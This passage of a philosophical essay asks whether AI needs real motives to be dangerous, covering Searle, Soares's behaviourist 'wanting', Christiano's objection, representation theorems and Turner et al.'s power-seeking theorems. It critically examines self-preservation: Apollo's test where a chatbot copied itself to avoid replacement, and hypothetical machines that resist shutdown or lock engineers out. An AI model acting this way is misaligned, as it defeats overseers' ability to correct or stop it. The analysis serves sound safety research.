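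Searle denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, literally played chess, because it was not conscious of doing so. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them. That person would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it meets the definition of a chess player. According to MIRI, Bostrom's argument stays the same whether we speak of Deep Blue's goals and beliefs or describe it without those words.

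MIRI allows that a machine might need consciousness to plan as well as people do. That would do little to support Searle, because any machine that planned that well would then be conscious, and might have real motives by his own test.

The comparison between artificial hearts and artificial minds may weaken the case that a machine must have experiences to be dangerous. In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), Ned O'Gorman observes that an artificial heart reproduces only some of what a heart does. It pumps blood, but he doubts that it could skip a beat in terror or wonder. We still count it as an artificial heart because a patient needs it to pump. Likewise, someone judging whether a machine is dangerous needs to know whether it can do certain things that minds do, such as planning, but may not need to know whether it also has experiences.

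Häggström, Hibbard and MIRI all deny that a machine needs a real motive to be dangerous, so they don't have to dispute Searle's view of consciousness.

### Malice and harm

Malice means wanting someone to suffer, and perhaps only a being with a mind in the full sense can want that. Causing harm requires much less. MIRI compares advanced AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. It only needs good strategies for seizing limited resources.

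A malicious machine would behave differently from an indifferent one. Suppose a machine has taken over a city's power stations to run its calculations. An indifferent machine would have no reason to keep harming the residents once they stopped getting in its way, whereas a malicious one would harm them even when this slowed the calculations down. The residents would care about this difference, but machines with z-indifference and z-malice would differ just as much. Whether the malice is real may matter when we decide whom to blame.

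In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. MIRI uses this as an example of harm from code that was good at doing something nobody intended. But the safety argument is about a different kind of harm without malice, from machines that would also act to prevent people from stopping them. Faulty trading software does not have to do that. Deep Blue is the better example because it could counter most of what its opponent tried.

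### Caring about survival

Some people still argue that machines have no real motives. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) finds no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live, unless we tell them to. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed for the essay, belongs to a school that explains thinking by the way living things maintain themselves. To survive, a living cell must constantly make its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, so some things are good for it and others bad. Di Paolo thinks a machine could care about its survival only if it had a body organised like this, with parts that depended on one another and could fail. Today's language models have no such body, and nothing they write affects whether they continue to exist.

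The essay concludes that survival has to be a system's core goal, not a subgoal as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had claimed. Di Paolo may well be right about what it takes to care, but the claim that machines would avoid shutdown to finish their tasks does not assume that they care. A chess program, for example, protects its king even though nothing happens to the program if it loses.

In the same essay, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, separately objects that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. Like Thorstad's remark about robbing a bank, this counts against the prediction that intelligent agents would seek power, and it would apply equally to agents with real motives. Mitchell also grants that systems with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if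 they're just role-playing". If she is right, Searle's argument fails, because a system that is only role-playing has no real motive.

The essay is more convincing about where a machine's apparent motives came from. Hinton had told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers said they would replace it. The essay compares his story with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an email saying that the company no longer shared this aim and was about to shut it down for that reason. This is poor evidence for a survival instinct, but it is compatible with Hinton's more careful claim that survival would be a subgoal.

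### Wanting without an inner life

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) proposed a definition that makes Searle's question unnecessary. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. We would not usually say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might describe it as having a goal, whatever was going on inside it.

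Soares was replying to people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want very much. They asked when the researchers who had expected goal-directed AI would change their minds. The models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and Soares thought this was more or less the same fact. His reasoning was:

1. Long tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody can foresee.
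2. A system will complete such tasks reliably only if it keeps returning to its target after each obstacle.
3. To keep returning to a target in this way is to want it in the behaviourist sense.
4. So AI systems will want things more as they become better at long tasks.

He then claimed that the system's target may differ from the one its developers chose. Natural selection favoured early humans who passed on their genes, but those humans wanted food, warmth and friends, and their descendants invented birth control. Finally, a system that is good at getting past obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

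Soares called his main point almost tautological, and the step from long tasks to some kind of persistence is plausible. The conclusion about shutdown needs further argument. A builder who finds a way round bad weather and late deliveries does not necessarily look for a way round the safety inspector. Similarly, a later review of the post suggests that a system might want to finish a long task but want even more to act with integrity. Its persistence might also have an internal basis that never makes turning against people attractive. Or people could decide not to build systems that carry out long tasks on their own, despite the economic pressure to do so.

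Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same sense of wanting in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, says that an AI that wants something will behave as though it does, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. It will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes and adapt when circumstances change.

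Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, illustrates this with a series of examples. A thermostat keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in all sorts of weather, so its behaviour is a little like wanting. But if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever, because it cannot detect that the heater isn't changing the reading.

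The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre saw a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, leave it at the entrance and go in to look around. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back, and went in to look around again. Fabre reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. She behaved more as though she wanted the cricket inside, although, according to the supplement, she may only have been following a more flexible rule.

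The supplement also explains why wanting is useful, which requires some account of what is inside the system. A driver who has learned the map can plan journeys that a driver who has only memorised a list of turns cannot. In the same way, a system does better if it has a model of the world, a way of searching for plans and a way of evaluating their outcomes. The book therefore defines wanting behaviourally but explains it functionally. Unlike the definition alone, the explanation gives us a reason to expect the behaviour to continue in new situations.

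*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a computational complexity blog, objects that the book treats a useful way of talking as fact. The post says the third chapter argues that we can reason about AI as if it had desires, while later chapters assume that a superintelligence has preferences and acts in its own interest. It counters that a computer only follows instructions, and that if an AI appears to pursue goals, that is a property of its training. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can tell from a program's code what its output will be like, but the post warns against mistaking our inability to understand a program for evidence that it has desires.

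One reader replied that a system can follow simple instructions at one level and still be an agent at a higher level. Another asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. The book's definition does not depend on the answer, because a program that follows instructions can still keep returning to a target, as chess programs do. It also does not matter that the behaviour comes from training, just as a cat is dangerous to a mouse even though natural selection gave the cat its habits.

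The complaint about the later chapters is more serious if those chapters rely on something the definition does not provide. A system can reliably bring about an outcome without having interests of its own. Even if it pursues an outcome very persistently, the person using it may be able to change which outcome it pursues.

### Whose goal is it?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this question in the discussion of Soares's post in 2023. Suppose a language model is good at answering the question "Which action would do most to bring about X?" It takes account of obstacles and proposes new plans when old ones fail. If someone connects it to the right equipment, it will often achieve X. By Soares's definition, it wants X. But if the user asks about Y instead, it will do the same for Y, so the user can change what it wants by changing the question.

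In Christiano's view, arguments about AI risk depend on our being unable to control what an AI wants, and unable to test it. He accused the post of relying on two meanings of the word:

- If an AI achieves a long task, then the whole system wanted to achieve it. This is true by definition.
- If an AI wants something, it will undermine people's tests and safety measures. This is plausible only if the AI has a goal that the people testing it did not choose and cannot easily change.

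The two claims use "want" in different senses, so together they do not show that any AI capable of long tasks will undermine our safety measures.

We can state the difference without mentioning minds. Let p be a prompt and G a goal. The model in Christiano's example satisfies

for every p there is a G such that, given p, the system pursues G despite obstacles,

while the risk argument is about systems that satisfy

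there is a G such that, for every p, the system pursues G despite obstacles.

When "for every" comes before "there is", the goal changes with the prompt, and when "there is" comes first, the goal stays the same. Both statements are about what a system would do in various situations, so a behavioural restatement can still express what Christiano wanted, as long as it specifies that the system would keep pursuing the same goal when people tried to change it.

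A real system could fall in between. An agent might accept any goal at the start of a task, then resist every attempt to change that goal until the task was finished. The chatbot in Apollo's test got its goal from a prompt, but if it had actually copied itself to another server, the company would still have had a problem.

Christiano thought AI systems might come to want things in the more dangerous sense, and he expected this to become more likely as they grew more capable. A system that got high reward in training across many different contexts might come to want the reward itself, or something that reliably went with it. But he did not think this had much to do with the length of a task. He also thought people who had expected goal-directed agents should already have changed their views somewhat, because language models were getting better at long tasks without showing such goals.

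Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts about AI, agreed that arguments for AI risk depend on our inability to notice and control what an AI wants, but he thought this inability should not be part of the definition of wanting. He proposed asking first whether systems that are good at long tasks want things, and then whether people can see and change what those systems want. An AI that wanted only what its user told it to want would be very safe, he said, but it would still want something. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and Kokotajlo hoped that developers could keep this writing an accurate record of what the model does. His own research was about what might happen if they could not.

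Kokotajlo is right that the questions are separate, and giving them separate names is clearer. But anyone who argues from success at long tasks then has to give a further reason for thinking that people will lose control of the goal. Soares's reason was that training tends to produce a tangle of goals that merely overlap with the intended one. He said he had supported this claim with even less argument than the first.

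### Planning one step at a time

In an earlier comment that participants in the discussion quoted, Soares had argued that for hard tasks, people can't avoid creating a machine that wants things by asking it for a complete plan and carrying out the plan themselves. A plan for a series of biology experiments would have to specify what to do after every possible result of the first experiment, then of the next, and so on, and would soon become too large to write down. Some results would also require new ideas, and the planner would need to have them in advance, even for results that never occurred. Even a chess program can't choose its move for every possible position at the start of a game, so it has to keep running as the game goes on.

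So something has to go on thinking while the task is under way. Other commenters pointed out that it need not be a machine with a long-term goal. We could ask a model what to do next, carry out its advice, report the result and ask again. Each answer would take account of the latest obstacle. One commenter compared this to an employee who does well at each day's work and a manager who cares where the work is leading. Developers could even train the model this way, by having people rate its work an hour at a time by how useful it seemed for a goal six months away. Such a model might learn only to take actions that its raters would like.

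Whether this counts as wanting depends on what we include in the system. The language model may pursue nothing from one question to the next, while the larger system, including the program that asks the questions, returns to the same target for months. If an engineer wrote that target as a line of text, the engineer can rewrite it. Soares's argument about planning shows that some part of the larger system must keep responding to events, but not that the model itself must have a lasting goal or that nobody could change the goal.

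Developers may still prefer to train the model on long tasks directly, if that makes it more efficient. A commenter who defended the step-by-step approach conceded that its advantages could disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. The agent's behaviour would then depend more on the model's own dispositions and less on the engineer's line of text.

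### Long tasks since 2023

AI agents have become much better at long tasks since this discussion. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

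Anyone who thought in 2023 that language models were harmless because they could not do long tasks now needs a different reason. The results also fit the first part of Soares's argument. Programming tasks that would take a person two days rarely go to plan, and an agent that gave up or got sidetracked at the first error would finish few of them. So today's agents probably want things, in the behaviourist sense, more than GPT-4 did, at least while working on a task.

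But METR's figures don't measure whether the agents have goals that last beyond the task. Each test gives the agent instructions and measures whether it succeeds. An agent that took up a new goal with each prompt could get the same score as one that always pursued a single goal of its own and completed METR's tasks because doing so served that goal. Soares and Christiano could therefore both have expected these results.

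Another participant in the 2023 discussion made a prediction meant to separate the two views. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that blinded judges would rate at least as highly as a random novel from an American bookshop. If AI could do this, he was 85 per cent confident that an AI basically as much of a tool as GPT-4 could do it. A critic answered that nearly the whole disagreement was about what it meant to be a tool, and that nobody could yet define this precisely. The deadline has passed, but the second half of the prediction still cannot be scored without such a definition.

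Formal measures of goal-directedness are one attempt to provide it. Researchers also look for lasting goals more directly by studying whether language models have stable preferences. For METR's kind of task, a simple test would be to change the instructions halfway through. An agent whose goal came only from the prompt should switch to the new task. If it kept working towards the old result, or if agents with quite different instructions kept pursuing the same unrequested outcome, that would be evidence of the kind of wanting that Christiano thought the risk argument needed.

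## Beliefs and desires derived from choices

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, seems to offer a way to avoid these disputes about wanting. According to its representation theorems, if an agent's choices are consistent enough, we can work out from them how much it values each outcome and how likely it thinks each event is. If the theorems show what they appear to, we could base a safety argument on something very like beliefs and desires, inferred from the agent's behaviour without examining its internal workings.

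### From choices to numbers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem relies on four assumptions, or axioms, about an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
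- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good for it as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, then it also prefers a certain chance of L to the same chance of M, as long as it gets the same thing otherwise.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when

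Σₓ L(x)u(x) > Σₓ M(x)u(x)

where L(x) is the probability of x in lottery L. Each sum is the lottery's expected utility, an average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose Anna likes going to the theatre best, dinner out second, and an evening at home least. We give the theatre a utility of 1 and the evening at home a utility of 0. We then find a lottery between the theatre and home that she likes as much as dinner. If the lottery has a 70 per cent chance of the theatre, dinner has a utility of 0.7. We can do the same for every other outcome, and as long as Anna satisfies the axioms, we can use the utilities to predict her choices between all other lotteries.

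The utility scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. If we had given the theatre 10 and home 4, dinner would have had a utility of 8.2, and we would have predicted the same choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, note that most economists therefore consider it meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives the probabilities from preferences too. Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. For example, we could let Anna choose between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If she doesn't mind which she gets, we assign her a probability of one half for rain. If she prefers the coin, we assign a lower probability.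 With stronger axioms than the four above, Savage could assign a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome.

Savage derived probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. The probabilities look like degrees of belief, and the utilities look like strengths of desire. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the general form of such results. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain constraints, we can represent them as the result of maximising expected utility with a particular probability function and utility function.

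### The money pump

The usual argument for expecting a machine's choices to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with C. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and 1 coin, and it accepts because it prefers B. It then pays 1 coin to exchange B for A, and another to exchange A for C. It now has C again but is 3 coins poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent has no coins left. Philosophers call this a money pump.

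Safety writers have drawn a general conclusion from cases like this. Omohundro's self-improving systems, for example, turn their goals into a utility function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits a version of the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, though he is sceptical of it himself. In outline:

1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is open to sure losses.
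2. Whatever makes a system capable, such as training or its own efforts to improve, will tend to remove sure losses.
3. So we will be able to represent a sufficiently capable agent as maximising expected utility.

None of these steps mentions a belief or a desire. If the conclusion were true and a utility function amounted to a set of desires, a capable machine would have desires whether or not anyone had tried to give it any.

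Human choices are a problem for the second step. Many people would choose 3,000 dollars for certain over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 dollars, but would choose a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the person has only a one-in-four chance of getting either option. So by the independence axiom, anyone who takes the 3,000 in the first case should also take the chance of 3,000 in the second. Meacham and Weisberg cite extensive evidence that people reliably violate expected utility theory in such choices. They also mention people who drive an extra three miles for cheaper petrol, even though the extra petrol they burn costs more than they save. These people still pursue goals, and some pursue power, so machines as inconsistent as people would not necessarily be harmless.

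### Do losses force an agent to be consistent?

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, rejected the first step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Safety writers had claimed that certain theorems prove this step, but Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences that satisfy their axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and their theorem does not mention losses. Anyone who wants to show that violating an axiom leads to losses needs a separate argument, such as a money pump, and has to defend its assumptions.

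He thought that the argument fails for completeness in particular. Suppose a collector owns a painting and cannot say whether she would rather have a certain sculpture. She isn't exactly indifferent, because an extra pound on either side would not settle the matter. She has no objection to trading the painting for the sculpture, or to then paying a pound to trade back, but after both trades she has lost a pound for nothing. If she never chooses something worse than an option she has already turned down, she will not pay to get the painting back after giving it up for free. This rule prevents the loss without making her preferences complete.

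We can represent the collector as maximising utility in a single series of trades, because once she has the sculpture she behaves just like someone who prefers it. But on another occasion she might choose the painting over the sculpture, and on a third she might choose the sculpture over the painting plus a pound. No utility function over art and money fits both choices, because it would have to rate the painting at least as highly as the painting plus a pound. The gap in her preferences shows up in her behaviour even though she loses nothing by it. Gaps like this could matter for safety, because a machine with no preference between stopping today and stopping next week might not give up anything to change the date.

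The philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023). He concluded that even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it does not follow that it will act as if it maximises expected utility, although understanding why the argument fails can teach us something about how to model such systems. One difficulty is that a flaw in an agent's preferences costs it money only if somebody exploits the flaw. A machine with circular preferences among three typefaces may never meet anyone who charges it to switch between them, and training cannot correct those preferences if they never cause a loss during training. Even if the machine met such a trader, it could notice where the trades were leading and refuse the last one. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents who look ahead, but these need further assumptions about how the agents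 reason.

A defender of the argument could claim only that agents tend towards consistency, not that the theorems prove they will be consistent. If a developer trains a system to make money, and it keeps paying for trades that return it to where it started, training will probably correct this. That seems right, but the training pushes the system towards consistency about money, in the kinds of situation that come up in training. We need evidence about the training to know how far the consistency extends, and the theorems cannot provide it.

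### Two readings of utility

Suppose a machine's choices do satisfy the axioms. Dietrich and List distinguish two views of what its utility function would be. On the behaviourist view, it merely summarises the machine's choices. On the mentalist view, it represents a real state that causes those choices and that, like an electron, we cannot observe directly. In their example, a man called Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. A mentalist can say that he bought it because he preferred coffee. For a behaviourist, "he prefers coffee" only means that he chooses it in circumstances like these.

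They defend mentalism in economics with an argument from ordinary scientific practice:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions contain functions that play the roles of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories require are real.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally accept that people have states that play these roles.

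They hold that playing the role of a belief or preference is at least a sign of being one, so they count these as mental states. They leave aside what it feels like to have them. Their mentalism is therefore much less demanding than Strawson's or Searle's, and a safety argument that adopted it would be close to the functional restatement.

The argument applies to a machine only if the best theory of that machine contains a utility function. That condition is plausibly met by a chess program that scores positions and chooses the move with the highest score. Whether a language model meets it is an open question, and showing that some utility function fits the model's choices would not settle it. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller even though it isn't one.

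They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head that gives him all the beliefs and values of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences (by which they mean his dispositions to act) unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he keeps choosing to protect her. Because his choices are the same as before, the theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and values. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise points out that nothing in a representation theorem guarantees that the probabilities are the agent's actual degrees of belief.

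An interpretationist would deny that this could happen. If Holmes would protect Irene Adler in every situation, then he wants her to be safe, whatever the blow did to him. A functionalist can allow for it, but will add that a state that never influences what Holmes does hardly plays the role of a desire. The case is most worrying if the separation between his values and his choices is temporary, because Irene Adler cannot tell from his choices so far whether he will start acting on his new values next week.

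### The case for leaving the mind out

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading, though she is not a behaviourist about minds in general. She argues that agents choose in many ways, including by habit, on impulse and after long deliberation, and that decision theory can describe all of them if it makes no claims about the mechanism. Researchers have successfully applied it to rats and pigeons, for example. This breadth makes the behavioural reading attractive for studying machines whose workings nobody fully understands.

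Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are the wrong kind of thing to be ordinary desires. Suppose someone drinks coffee on most mornings because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to steady her nerves. If her options are just "coffee" and "tea", her preferences are inconsistent. To make them consistent, we have to describe the options in more detail, such as "coffee on a morning with no meeting", and we may also need to include whether she is late and whether there is enough left for her flatmate. She is unlikely to have a separate attitude to each of these detailed options. Her choices come from a few simple desires, for a nice taste and steady nerves. We can infer those desires from the pattern of her choices, but Thoma thinks that the utilities in the model are not those desires.

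Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, replies that functionalists can also ignore the mechanism. If a preference is whatever plays a certain causal role, then a habit, a calculation or a circuit might play it. Beck also presents a standard objection to the behavioural reading, that we cannot explain a choice by a preference if the preference just is the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by bringing many choices under one pattern, without naming their cause. Such an explanation may be enough for economists describing a market, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know which part of a machine to change.

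The other objection is about belief. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. If we conclude that he prefers wasabi, we will make bad predictions about his next meal. Similarly, a robot that presses a button without knowing that the button will switch it off has not shown that it is content to be off. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that we have to take account of the agent's beliefs when we describe the options, but denies that this undermines the behavioural reading of preference. Her position is coherent, but it means that even a committed defender of the behavioural reading needs something like beliefs to say what an agent has chosen.

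Guala rejects both readings and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different physical causes. For safety arguments, this view has much the same consequences as a functional restatement. It allows any mechanism but does not reduce preferences to choices.

### Same bets, different beliefs

The two readings also differ over whether there is more to know about an agent once we know how it would bet. Suppose Ada thinks there is an even chance of rain tomorrow, and money is worth the same to her in either case. Ben thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of rain, but money is worth three times as much to him when it rains, because he will need taxis. We offer each of them a bet that pays x if it rains and y if it stays dry. (Either amount can be negative.) The expected utilities are:

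Ada: ½ · x + ½ · y

Ben: ¼ · 3x + ¾ · y = ¾ · x + ¾ · y

Ben's total is always one and a half times Ada's, so they rank all such bets in the same order, and they accept and reject the same ones. We therefore cannot tell from their bets who thinks rain is more likely.

Savage's theorem yields a single probability for rain only because it assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. It would assign even odds to both of them, which is wrong about Ben. Meacham and Weisberg mention this as a way someone could satisfy all the axioms without having the beliefs and utilities that the theorem assigns.

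We could tell Ada and Ben apart by giving each an umbrella. Ben no longer needs taxis, so money is now worth the same to him whether or not it rains, and he starts betting as though rain has a one-in-four chance. Ada's bets do not change. A behaviourist can fairly point out that this is still a difference in behaviour, but we can learn Ben's belief from it only if we assume the umbrella changed what money is worth to him and not how likely he thinks rain is.

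The same ambiguity could arise in a safety test. Suppose a machine declines to buy a backup power supply. It may badly want to keep running but think a power cut unlikely, or it may expect a power cut and not mind much. If engineers tell it that they will cut the power tonight, it will probably buy the supply in the first case but not in the second. Researchers who try to infer a system's reward from its behaviour face a similar problem.

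### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection. If utilities can depend on everything that happens, then any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be a complete history of what a system observes and does, and let π be its policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation. We define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π selects at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

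A system that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, whatever the world is like, and no system can get more. Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories of constant twitching. The agent in the money pump likewise maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it pays 3 coins to end up where it started, so it has lost nothing by that function.

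Redescribing the options in this way is often reasonable. Dietrich and List discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who can choose a large, a medium or a small apple politely takes the medium one. When the large apple has gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices, since he takes the medium apple over the small one the first time and the small over the medium the second. He prefers not to take the biggest apple on offer, and his choices are consistent once we describe the options that way, so we should not conclude that he is irrational. The choices of Thoma's coffee drinker also become consistent only if we redescribe the options. But if we may redescribe them however we like, we can make anyone's choices consistent.

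Meacham and Weisberg make a related complaint, using the example of the people who drive too far for cheap petrol. We could say these people get enough satisfaction from a bargain to make the trip worthwhile. But if we count every impulse and habit as part of a person's utility, then utility is just whatever part of their preferences their beliefs don't explain, and it becomes trivial that people maximise it.

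The natural reply to Shah is to limit what utilities can range over. Suppose a delivery robot's utility depends only on the number of parcels it has delivered by midnight. This is a substantial claim, because the robot would be evidence against it if it stopped to twitch when it could be delivering parcels. If the claim is true, it also lets us predict what the robot will do in new situations. An engineer who comes to switch it off at noon can expect it to avoid her if it can, because it will deliver more parcels that way. If we say only that the robot maximises some utility function over whole histories, we cannot predict what it will do when she arrives, because that function might give 1 to histories in which it stops whenever somebody asks.

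The theorems do not determine which limit to choose. Safety writers often assume that an AI will care about some future state of the world, such as the number of paperclips in it. A machine that also cares about how it gets results, and would rather stop than disobey, could be just as consistent. A developer might be trying to build such a machine, and requiring that capable agents avoid sure losses does not rule it out.

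Another reply is that we should prefer simple utility functions. Shah's function for the delivery robot is as complicated as the robot's behaviour, because we can't write the function down until we know everything the robot would do. "Maximise the number of parcels by midnight" is much shorter, and it lets us predict actions we have not yet seen. This is a good reason to prefer the shorter description when it fits. But somebody still has to check that it fits, and simplicity does not guarantee that it will still fit when the robot first discovers that it can lock the engineer out.

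The purely behavioural reading can make predictions only if we limit what utilities may range over, because otherwise no possible behaviour would count against it. A behaviourist can propose such a limit and test it against what the system does. Relying on the limit in untested situations is harder to justify, unless we know from the system's design what it takes into account when it chooses, as we do with AlphaZero.

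## Power-seeking theorems for agents that maximise utility

Several writers have tried to prove that a machine that maximises an unknown utility function would probably seek power. Real machines may not maximise any utility function exactly, but the theorems are still useful here. Anyone who proves a theorem has to state its assumptions, so we can check what each result assumes about the agent's desires and beliefs.

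*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) traces power-seeking to the structure of the agent's environment, particularly to how many different futures each action leaves open. The paper was a response to people who suspected that worries about power-seeking machines come from imagining that machines are like humans.

### Markov decision processes

They modelled the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

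- a finite set of states that the world can be in
- a finite set of actions
- for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which determines how much a reward still counts after each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

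A policy gives an action for every state. If it takes the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value is the expected total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every starting state. If the discount factor γ is close to 0, rewards beyond the next step count for little, and if it is close to 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

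Researchers normally choose a reward function and look for an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues instead asked which actions would be optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have.

### The shutdown example

Suppose an engineer wants to switch a machine off. If the machine allows this, the world ends up in state A and stays there. If the machine stays on, it can choose between B and C, and the world will stay in whichever it chooses. The machine is very patient, so only the final state matters to it. There are six ways it could rank the three states:

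| Ranking, best first | Best choice |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | shut down |
| A, C, B | shut down |
| B, A, C | stay on |
| B, C, A | stay on |
| C, A, B | stay on |
| C, B, A | stay on |

If every ranking of the three states is equally likely, staying on is best in two thirds of cases, because each state is equally likely to rank first and the machine can reach two of them only by staying on. This holds even if the machine doesn't fear death or value its own existence. If staying on gave it a choice of 99 states instead of two, the figure would be 99 per cent.

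The result depends on how much weight the machine gives to later rewards. With γ = 0, it would choose between shutdown and staying on by comparing only the rewards of the states that immediately follow. If those rewards come from the same distribution, the machine is as likely to choose shutdown as staying on, however many options staying on would leave open later.

### What "most reward functions" means

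Turner and colleagues did not have to assume that all rankings are equally likely. They grouped reward functions into sets called orbits. An orbit contains every reward function that can be made by rearranging one function's numbers among the states. For example, if a function gives 5 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, its orbit includes the function that gives 0 to A, 5 to B and 1 to C. An action tends to be optimal for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it.

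We can prove that this holds for staying on:

1. Take any reward function for which shutting down is strictly best. It gives A the highest reward.
2. Swap the rewards of A and B. Now B has the highest reward, so staying on is strictly best.
3. Two different reward functions are still different after the swap, so each one that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours staying on.
4. Therefore at least as many members of each orbit favour staying on.

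The reward functions that give C the highest reward also favour staying on, and none of them is paired with one that favours shutdown. So more reward functions usually favour staying on than favour shutdown.

The general theorems work in the same way. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, differing only in the names of the states, we can pair up the reward functions as we did above. An exact copy is hard to find in a realistic environment, but for very patient agents Turner and colleagues could ignore the states that the agent only passes through. They proved that the optimal policies of such agents tend not to end up in any given state where the world can remain for good if other such states are within reach. Shutdown is one of these states, and a machine that has shut down cannot reach the others, so these policies tend to avoid it. Similarly,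 if we keep the rules of the video game Pac-Man but replace the scoring with an arbitrary reward function, then for most reward functions it is best not to let the ghosts catch the player straight away, because the game can end up in many more ways if the player survives.

"Most" here means that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues pointed out that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also said they had not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power. The two thirds in the shutdown example is a proportion of possible rankings, and it becomes a probability only if we assume something about how machines get their goals.

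### Power as the average value of a position

So far the example has shown that staying on tends to be best, but not that it counts as seeking power. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of (V(s) − R(s))

where V(s) is the value of an optimal policy starting from s, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. They subtracted R(s) because the agent can no longer do anything about the state it is already in. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

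If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards is n/(n + 1) on average. The machine's power is therefore 1/2 after it shuts down, because only A remains, and 2/3 while it can still choose between B and C. In this sense, staying on is more power-seeking than shutting down.

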